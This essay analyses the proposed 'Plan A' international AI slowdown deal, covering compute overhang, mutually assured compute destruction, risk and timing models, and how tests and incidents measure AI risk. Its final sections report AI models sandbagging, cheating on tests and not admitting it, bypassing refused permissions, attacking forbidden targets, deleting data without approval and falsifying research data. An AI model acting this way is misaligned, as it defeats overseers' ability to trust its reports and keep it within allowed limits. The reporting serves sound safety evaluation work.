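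Holding algorithms back while compute grows may also be difficult. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements in language-model training gave a bigger advantage over older methods when developers used more compute. That limits what hidden projects could gain, but it also means that existing methods could become more valuable as companies added chips. Forethought considers this moderate evidence that limits on algorithms would be ineffective without limits on compute. If that is right, regulators couldn't predict a system's capabilities just by counting its chips, and would have to test each system against the ceiling.

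### How the overhang grows

One of Plan A's authors concedes that the extra compute could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all, unless governments prepare for the deal to fail. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on Plan A's "dry tinder", has tried to estimate how much more dangerous a collapse of the deal would become.

Davidson starts from one of Plan A's supplements, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. Over three years this multiplies the stock by 126, which he rounds to 100. He then counts one more year at that rate and six years of about 1.6-fold growth (0.2 orders of magnitude), which together multiply the stock by about 80. He rounds this to 100 as well, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much AI compute as in 2030.

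The authors estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So if compute has grown by a factor of *C*, the explosion speeds up by

5^(log₁₀ *C*).

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25. A ten-thousandfold increase is four, which gives 625.

| If the deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
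| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Kokotajlo's statement that a later race might run on ten or a hundred times as much compute fits Davidson's figure for 2033, but not the one for 2040. The 2040 figure is also less certain. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for compute growth in the second half of the decade, which would make the speed-up in 2040 about 240 to 1,600 times. The results depend even more on the estimate that tenfold more compute makes the explosion five times faster. If it only tripled the speed, the explosion would be 9 times faster in 2033 and 81 times faster in 2040.

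A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that compute can't shorten everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, running more experiments in parallel won't produce that result any sooner. To make a year of progress in a day, AI researchers would have to avoid nearly every such delay.

Waits that no amount of compute could shorten could change these numbers a great deal. If they made up a tenth of a year-long explosion, then an explosion that began in 2033 would take about 50 days instead of two weeks. One that began in 2040 would take about 37 days instead of 14 hours, so the speed-up would be about tenfold instead of 600-fold. If the waits made up only a hundredth of the year, the explosion in 2040 would take just over four days. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the most extreme figures, but governments would still have only days or weeks to react.

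Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods before regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could use all the banned methods almost at once, on a stock of hardware that had been growing for years. Many more companies and countries would also have enough compute and know-how to start their own intelligence explosion, so any one of them could end the pause.

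How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the chips built under the deal could make one possible. An optimist about AI should therefore worry more about the overhang than a pessimist should.

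A halt doesn't automatically avoid the problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the project's version of an indefinite halt lets chip research and manufacturing continue. After several decades of better chips, a race could start with far more compute than would ever have been built under Plan A. The commenter would also ban research into more efficient chips, and thinks this might be the most important rule.

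### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the overhang by making sure that the new compute wouldn't outlast the deal, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Nearly all new American data centres would be in Mongolia and nearly all new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival. American chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

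An author argues that if the data centres were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one side might successfully defend its own, or the rival might decide that an attack wasn't worth the trouble. In Mongolia, American staff could not hold off the Chinese army, but they could wreck the equipment before they left. Ideally, each side would destroy its own machines without any fighting.

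Both countries would then fall back on compute in "cold storage", which the other side couldn't threaten. The parties would agree on the amount in advance, to match the balance of power before the deal. They might also be able to store chips that can run only one safer model, with its weights built into the hardware.

The idea of basing stability on sabotage predates Plan A. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by anything from secretly damaging training runs to bombing data centres. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, classes MACD as a version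 of their idea. The main difference is that under Plan A, states would agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy. One of the three complained under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan A did not credit them, and an author apologized and promised a citation.

The host countries might not cooperate. A critic whom thezvi quotes can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Washington had picked Canada because it could easily attack the data centres there. Thezvi doesn't think getting Canada to agree would be especially hard if the money was good enough. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when their governments have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. Asked about Mongolia's small electricity grid, an author replied that new power plants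 would be built alongside the data centres.

### Could the threat be carried out?

Destroying a rival's compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the enforcing country noticed the breach, acted in time and was willing to accept the consequences. Davidson sees difficulties in meeting each of these conditions.

If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over. Even if it wasn't, the cheater could have been copying its latest weights and algorithms to a safe place, and would have a head start once it rebuilt its data centres. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to do this work. He admits this is tricky, because people who want to strengthen the equipment also need to study its flaws.

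A breach might also be ambiguous. A critic of the AI Futures Project compares MACD with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are coming. Each side knows this, and knows that the other knows it. Signs of a dangerous AI project would be much less clear. The critic asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if the only warning came from a panel of quarrelsome experts who thought someone might have launched. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement expects countries to cheat quietly and keep each violation too small to justify retaliation. The commenter says Plan A concedes in a footnote that a cheater could hide forbidden research inside ordinary-looking data on the monitored channels.

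The enforcing country would then have to move quickly. By Davidson's figures, a three-day delay in 2033 would take up a fifth of the explosion. A cheater could secretly disable the kill switches in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson proposes forbidding every country, including the United States, from having any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

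The arrangement gets more complicated if Europe catches up. Some of Europe's data centres would presumably have to be where China could destroy them, and others where the United States could. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also work together to start an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

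Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to act. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under MACD the same fear would discourage them from enforcing the deal. The enforcing country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, not just its data centres, because the robots could soon rebuild the factories and the factories could soon replace the chips. Plan A therefore puts chip factories and robots in special zones that the rival can attack. By the late 2030s, most of the physical economy might be in these zones. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy.

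The cold-storage rule gives China another reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. The stored compute would be split as it was before the deal, 80% to the United States and 8% to China. If China enforced the deal, America's advantage in compute would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. Another critic worried that China might trigger the destruction on purpose because its economy depended less on chips. Both concerns could be right, since China might gain economically and still fall behind in AI. But if nobody can tell whether China would benefit from enforcing the deal, its threat to do so is less useful.

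Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would solve the problem of hesitation, but any false alarm could be disastrous. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be nearly 10%. If the evidence is as ambiguous as the critic describes, the yearly chance might be higher than 1%.

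A reader of Forethought's essay thinks sufficiently good verification of compute would solve most of these problems. It would help with detection, and clear proof might make leaders more willing to act, but it would not reduce the economic loss they would have to accept.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, calls Davidson's criticism constructive. One of Plan A's authors also clarified in the discussion under their announcement that they favour growth through compute as part of a deal that includes MACD. That condition is important because their argument for adding so many chips no longer holds if governments can't make the threat of destruction credible.

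### Slow algorithms on limited chips

Davidson proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new AI compute and new chip factories, and capabilities would rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the world would have roughly as much compute as it had when the deal began. Pausing would also be easier because nobody could finish an intelligence explosion within days.

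The drawback is that AI systems would probably be harder to understand, because developers with less compute would have more reason to replace huge models that reason in words with smaller ones that use neuralese. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to align such systems unless they enforce a ban on them forever. Under Plan A, very capable readable AI would do most of the work of developing these systems, whereas under his alternative people would develop them earlier, with help from less capable readable AI.

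Algorithms would also leak to covert projects, which Plan A estimates could use much of what legal companies publish. Davidson suggests improving security at AI companies, favouring methods that need large amounts of compute, and designing software and chips for each other so that the best software runs very inefficiently on a cheater's hardware. These measures might help, but better security would probably mean publishing less, which would make it harder for outside researchers to check what companies were doing.

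The Forethought reader who trusts verification so much considers the alternative meaningfully worse than Plan A. The reader argues that better algorithms arrive unpredictably, and that somebody might discover how to build AI that learns from very little data and keeps learning on the job. American and Chinese officials would also have to agree on which research was acceptable, whereas chips are relatively easy to regulate. The point about unpredictability seems right, because a government has a rough idea of what it will get from 20% more chips but not from a line of research it permits.

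Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with algorithms because he thinks that choice would be easier to reverse. If researchers found that they couldn't trust models with hidden reasoning, governments could allow more data centres and go back to models with readable reasoning, although construction would take time. If governments started with chips and then found that MACD didn't work, they would have to destroy an enormous number of data centres and factories, and people would resist giving up anything so valuable.

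This is a strong argument about chips, but algorithmic progress is also irreversible. Governments could theoretically dismantle a data centre they regretted building, whereas they could never remove knowledge of a method from a hidden project. Starting with algorithms preserves the most freedom if the parties are fairly confident that no large covert project exists. If they suspect one, the case for starting with chips is stronger.

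### Letting scarcity set the pace

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of a long halt who also worked on the publication of *AI 2040* proposes a related plan called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but would not try to stop algorithmic progress. They would expect the shortage of chips to slow that progress considerably, and the supporter thinks the plan might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another participant rates it among about five plans that can compete with the published version of Plan A. Under Plan A*, regulators wouldn't need to judge each new training method, so they would have much less to argue about.

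The plan depends on algorithms needing compute to improve, which has some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress using time horizons, the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of time horizons, because algorithmic progress would slow too.

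However, their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the danger a deal is supposed to prevent. The model may describe the past few years well but fail once AI systems do most AI research. If thousands of these systems could find better algorithms using existing chips, chip scarcity would no longer slow progress enough, and regulators would have to restrict research after all. Plan A* therefore looks most promising before AI research is close to full automation.

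Governments could also choose a middle course between freezing compute and increasing it ten-thousandfold. The Forethought reader who criticized Davidson's alternative also asks whether slowing chip production would make sense under Plan A. If the parties let compute grow only tenfold by 2040, then by the authors' estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about ten weeks. That would leave time to detect a breach and decide how to respond. Developers would have less compute to spend on safer designs, so the parties would need to find out how much those designs require before settling on a limit.

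## How can the risks be weighed against each other?

A tight limit on compute would make the deal's collapse less dangerous, but it would also leave developers less compute for safer designs. Most choices about pace lower one risk but raise another. A small quantitative model can illustrate this trade-off. Most of its numbers are invented, so it can't determine what governments should do, but it shows which disagreements matter most.

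Suppose researchers have to finish an amount of safety work, *W*, before anyone can build superintelligence safely. We can measure *W* in years of work at today's speed. If the parties hold AI at capability level *c*, safety work goes *s(c)* times as fast as it does today and takes *W* ÷ *s(c)* years. Each year carries a risk *m(c)* that people lose control of the AI, and a risk *h* that the deal ends or a covert project overtakes it. The total exposure to risk is

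(*m(c)* + *h*) × *W* ÷ *s(c)*,

and the chance of finishing the work before anything goes wrong is *e*^(−exposure).

More capable AI shortens the wait but makes each year more dangerous. Exposure is smallest where

*m′(c)* ÷ (*m(c)* + *h*) = *s′(c)* ÷ *s(c)*.

The left side is the proportional rise in total yearly risk from a small increase in capability, and the right side is the proportional rise in the speed of safety work. The parties should raise capability until a further small increase would raise both by the same proportion. A step that speeds up safety work by 50% and raises yearly risk by 10% is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the two figures were swapped.

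### Where to stop

Let *W* be 20 years and *h* be 7%, the yearly risk implied by Plan A's estimate that the deal has an even chance of lasting ten years. The parties could hold AI at one of three levels:

| | Today's level | Top-expert level | Beyond top-expert level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of safety work | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Yearly risk of losing control | 0.2% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Years needed | 20 | 5 | 2 |
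| **Chance of finishing first** | **24%** | **65%** | **58%** |
| Chance that people lose control first | 2% | 6% | 31% |
| Chance that the deal fails first | 74% | 29% | 11% |

Raising AI capabilities from today's level to top-expert level makes safety work four times as fast and increases total yearly risk only from 7.2% to 8.5%. Going beyond that level speeds up the work by a further factor of 2.5 but more than triples the yearly risk.

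The halt does badly because it takes 20 years, and few deals with a 7% yearly risk last that long. Today's level gives the best chance of finishing only if *h* is below about 0.23%, which would mean a 98% chance of lasting ten years. None of the comparisons with earlier treaties suggests a risk nearly that low. The highest level is best only if *h* is above about 10.8%. This is more plausible, since one Plan A author's estimate for the first five years works out to 8 to 10% a year. Adding the same author's 20% risk from covert projects, spread over ten years, would also raise the 7% to about 9%.

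So far, the model counts the end of the deal as a total failure. This is too harsh, because the parties might negotiate a new deal, or the race that followed might turn out well. If the deal's end leads to disaster only half the time, the chance of a good outcome rises to 61% at today's level, 80% at top-expert level and 64% beyond it. Halting at today's level gains the most because nearly all of its failures come from the deal ending.

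This change also makes the result more sensitive to the danger of top-expert-level AI. Holding at today's level now comes out better if the risk of losing control at top-expert level is above about 7.5% a year, compared with about 22% without the change. The 7.5% threshold is five times the figure in the table, but nobody has measured this risk, and reasonable people could easily disagree about it by a factor of five. Someone who doubts that people could contain millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts might easily choose 10% and prefer the halt.

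### How much depends on invented numbers?

Only *h* comes from a published estimate, which is itself a judgement. The amount of work, its speeds and the risks of losing control are invented.

The yearly risk of losing control is a more important unknown than the fourfold speed-up. Experiments suggest that AI agents can speed up some safety work, but not by how much overall. With the other numbers unchanged, though, top-expert-level AI would only need to make the work about 1.55 times as fast to match the halt.

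The comparison also depends on the amount of work, *W*. If *W* were 100 years instead of 20, the work would take 100 years under the halt and 25 under the pause at top-expert level, so either deal would probably end before researchers finished. The chances of a good outcome would then be about 49% for the halt and 48% for the pause. Nearly all of the halt's chance, and about three quarters of the pause's, would come from cases where the deal ends before the work is done and things turn out well anyway. The case for scaling therefore depends on AI speeding up the work enough to finish it within the likely lifetime of the deal. If the work would take people hundreds or thousands of years, as a Plan A author thinks it might, a fourfold speed-up wouldn't be nearly enough.

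The model also leaves out the one-off risk of each step up in capability. A new system might escape in its first week, before its operators understand it, and holding it at the same level afterwards wouldn't help. If the deal's end is counted as half as bad as a disaster, scaling to top-expert level would still be better than the halt as long as the steps' combined one-off risk was below about 24%.

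The model also assumes that AI reaches top-expert level instantly. If the climb instead takes five years, during which safety work averages twice today's speed and the yearly risk of losing control averages 0.8%, the chance of finishing first falls from 65% to 55%. With a two-year climb, it would be 61%. The faster climb is therefore better unless hurrying adds a one-off risk of more than about 10%, for example because engineers have less time to test each system. The model gives a fairly strong reason to reach top-expert level eventually, but a much weaker reason to rush.

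Risks would also change over time. If *h* is 9% for five years and 4.5% after that, the pause has a 59% chance of finishing and the halt has 31%, so the gap narrows. Control might improve as people gain experience with the systems, or get worse as the systems find weaknesses in it.

Finally, the model counts finished safety work as success, although someone would still have to build superintelligence. If building it carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the pause's chance of a good outcome would fall from 80% to 73% and the halt's from 61% to 58%.

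### Halting, scaling slowly or racing

The model can also include a race if we treat the end of the deal as the start of one. The comparison then depends on how likely a race is to go well:

| Course | Race goes well 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt at today's level | 39% | 61% | 90% |
| Scale to top-expert level and hold | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Scale beyond top-expert level and hold | 60% | 64% | 68% |
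| Race from the start | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The pessimistic column is close to the view of the Plan A author who gives a 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown. On that view, either kind of deal is much better than a race, even though the deal may well fail. In the optimistic column, the halt, the pause at top-expert level and the race are practically tied. An optimist could reasonably decide that a one-point gain doesn't justify the inspections and the lost growth.

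The overhang further weakens the optimist's case for a deal. The table assumes that a race after a collapse would be no more dangerous than a race today. If so many chips had piled up by then that the optimist's chance of a good outcome from that race fell from 90% to 50%, scaling slowly would give an 80% chance overall. That is clearly worse than the 90% from racing at the start. For the pessimist, a fall from 20% to 10% in the later race would lower the overall chance from scaling slowly by only about three points.

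However, the model omits the benefit of safety work done before a collapse. Researchers would finish 12 of the 20 units of work in three years at top-expert level, compared with three units under a halt.

The model also gives both kinds of deal the same chance of lasting, although supporters of a halt expect its single rule to hold up better. The two would do equally well if a halt had a yearly risk of collapse of about 2% and the scaling deal still had 7%. Past arms treaties average about 3%, so a halt would have to be somewhat more durable than a typical treaty for decades. That seems optimistic to me, but 2% is a much easier standard to meet than 0.23%.

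### Learning before adopting

Economists have studied a similar choice and reached a more cautious answer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology. It grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry that has switched may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch only when

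extra output now > current rate of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

The loss includes the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced. Industries where a disaster would do the least harm should switch first, and others follow as confidence grows.

This can take decades. In an example from the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8%. The whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt a technology that grows by 2.6% a year. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years.

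In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a more capable technology more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. Companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. An AI deal could likewise open low-risk uses first, even while the capability ceiling stayed the same.

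They favor patience mainly because waiting is safe in their economy, which has no treaty that might collapse and no covert project that might catch up. In the earlier model's terms, *h* is zero. People in their economy also learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That might be roughly true of some harms from existing AI, but it is much less plausible for systems that nobody has built. Gans (2024) shows that if regulators learn mainly from real use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals harms sooner. This is particularly so when regulators can undo adoption.

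The model's numbers also don't transfer easily to Plan A. The model works only if the technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future, 4% in the example, and Plan A's economy would grow far faster than that. The disaster in the model also damages an economy that survives, whereas Plan A is concerned with human extinction.

Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether to use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If people who are already comfortable would gain little from becoming ten times richer, they shouldn't risk their lives for it. But a larger risk could be justified if AI would also help them live longer.

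### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day. A safe superintelligence might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill them. He also reports that in Jones's model, the risk worth taking is much higher when the model allows for AI that lowers death rates.

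Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, roughly what they would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is a statement about averages, and few people would want to take such a gamble. Bostrom himself points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The threshold also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

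People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Here are some of the waits that maximize life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
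| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if there is barely any, people die during the wait while the risk hardly falls. But some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to go ahead immediately, but when Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

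The formula behind the table implies a simple stopping rule. People should go ahead once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to

(death rate before − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before + yearly rate at which the risk falls).

When safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people following the rule would wait until the risk fell to about 19%. That figure is startlingly high, partly because of a simplification. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His simple model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay about threefold, although the true rate would rise as today's population aged. At a death rate of 0.75%, people following the rule would wait until the risk was about 6%.

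Bostrom's more detailed models are closer to Plan A. In them, safety research moves at a moderate pace until advanced AI exists, then speeds up because researchers can study the real system. In a typical case, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year for five years after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half, while the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause therefore usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that advanced AI should be developed quickly and then deployed slowly.

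A longer pause is better if medical progress reduces deaths in the meantime. In one case with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years if people continue to die at today's rate, but 6.3 years if medicine has already made death rare. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach everyone. Alexander is more hopeful in Astral Codex Ten, where he imagines Plan A bringing a cure for cancer by 2035. If he is right, top-expert-level AI would prevent many deaths during the wait for superintelligence, whereas medicine would progress more slowly under a halt at today's level.

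### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's paper counts only people who are already alive. This choice strongly affects its conclusion, because those people would lose years they can't get back during a delay, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations equal weight would accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

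*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn criticism for leaving out future people. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expects people to quote it as a vague argument for acceleration, despite its statement that it supports no particular policy. The reply was that the interests of living people could be one part of a more complete moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

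Living people's interests also differ. The old and the sick have less time to wait for a cure, so on average they have more to gain from an early attempt, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours moving sooner. It could favour waiting if life beyond about 70 added little, since the young would then have the most to lose, but Bostrom rejects that premise because people might value those years much more if they were healthy.

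If we assume that finishing the safety work would end these deaths, we can add them to the earlier model as another yearly risk of 0.75%. That alone is more than the 0.23% at which a halt stops being the best choice. With the model's other numbers unchanged, someone who counts only living people would therefore reject a halt even if the deal could never break. But a halt would again be the best choice if the yearly risk of losing control of top-expert-level AI were above about 3%.

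### Other catastrophes

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, like AI, could prevent future generations from existing, so they matter even to someone who cares mainly about those generations. Alexander thinks that after decades of delay, rather than centuries, these growing dangers would outweigh the falling danger from AI.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies this trade-off. According to Bostrom, the best time to build superintelligence in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year and that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year. People should then wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. If we replace the 0.1% with the deal's 7% annual chance of collapse and treat every collapse as a catastrophe, they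 should go ahead when the risk from AI is about 40%. A fragile deal can therefore make it look sensible to accept a very high risk from AI, which is a good reason to strengthen the deal first.

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to build dangerous systems sooner.

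Faster progress might reduce the other dangers. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Growth could then shorten the period in which people can build catastrophic weapons but can't yet afford enough protection from them. But Bostrom also warns that systems just short of superintelligence might help people make new bioweapons or push countries towards war. If so, raising the ceiling would increase the background risk as well as the risk of losing control, and the best stopping point would be lower.

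The balance would change again if researchers built AI that people could trust. In Plan A's scenario, governments then give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. Alexander thinks this would greatly reduce the danger of war and of countries breaking the deal. With *h* close to zero, there would be little reason to hurry, and people could take much longer over the final step to superintelligence.

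## What can tests and incidents show about risk?

The choice of pace depends a great deal on the yearly risk of losing control, which nobody knows. Developers can't measure it directly, because they would have to let control fail many times and count the failures. They can only collect evidence about what a system can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards would hold.

People lose control of an AI system only if it is capable of serious harm, acts in a way that leads to that harm, and gets past the safeguards. So convincing evidence against any one of these is also convincing evidence against loss of control. With weak systems, developers could rely on lack of capability, since they can't do much damage however badly they behave. If a deal let AI rise to top-expert level, the parties would lose that reassurance and depend on evidence about behaviour and safeguards, which is harder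 to get.

### What a system can do

Capability tests give a model a task and record whether it succeeds. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to Enikos' *Δύο μοντέλα της OpenAI «έσπασαν» σε λίγες ώρες το δυσκολότερο τεστ κυβερνοασφάλειας*. Although the designers had not planted a flaw, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment cut its other attempt short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

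A success like this is good evidence of ability under the test's conditions, but those conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access than the designers intended. The result doesn't show that Astra would do as well against a real company with a security team.

When a model fails a test, that is weaker evidence about its abilities than when it succeeds. It may fail because it has the wrong tools or poor instructions, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. So a low score can establish that a system is harmless only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance.

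High scores can mislead too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, though finding the shortcut can itself be a worrying skill.

Another limit of tests is that once a model succeeds 12 times out of 12, the same test can't show how much better its successor is. METR has this problem with time horizons, its measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To extend the scale, it would need tasks that take skilled people days or weeks. This would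 be a practical problem for a capability ceiling, because inspectors couldn't tell how far a system had exceeded their scale.

### What a system tends to do

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model is doing office work and meets a barrier it should respect, such as a refused permission. With the most time to reason, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built another test, which combined extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

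AISI's results for Astra were less reassuring. The institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra broke the rules 0%, 0.4% or 12% of the time depending on the test and the wording, so none of these figures is its general rate of misbehaviour.

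OpenAI tried to estimate a more realistic rate of misbehaviour by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate of 0.063% would still produce about 630 such flags in a million tasks.

A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

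Unlike tests, incidents happen in real conditions. A single incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible, as the attack on Hugging Face did for large groups of agents working together. But incidents don't give a reliable failure rate either, because people count only the ones they notice, so better monitoring can make a safer model look worse.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that risk is low. If the yearly risk of a disaster were 10%, the chance of three years without one would still be 73%. If it were 1%, the chance would be 97%. Three quiet years would do little to show which figure is right. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the blog thezvi, adds that risk may keep rising with capability during the quiet period, so a good record with weaker systems is only modestly reassuring about stronger ones.

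Researchers can also study a model's internal workings for warning signs that don't show in its behaviour. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that analysis of its internals suggests it recognizes at the time that these actions break the rules. This is useful because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different correction from one that understands the rule and breaks it. But these methods rest on large simplifications, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they can mislead. A suspicious pattern is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is much less informative while researchers can explain only part of what a model does.

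### Whether safeguards would hold

People or AI systems test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. OpenAI tests Astra's refusals with requests that attacking models designed to get around them. Half of the requests in each set come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use in training, and these help show whether Astra has learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it has seen.

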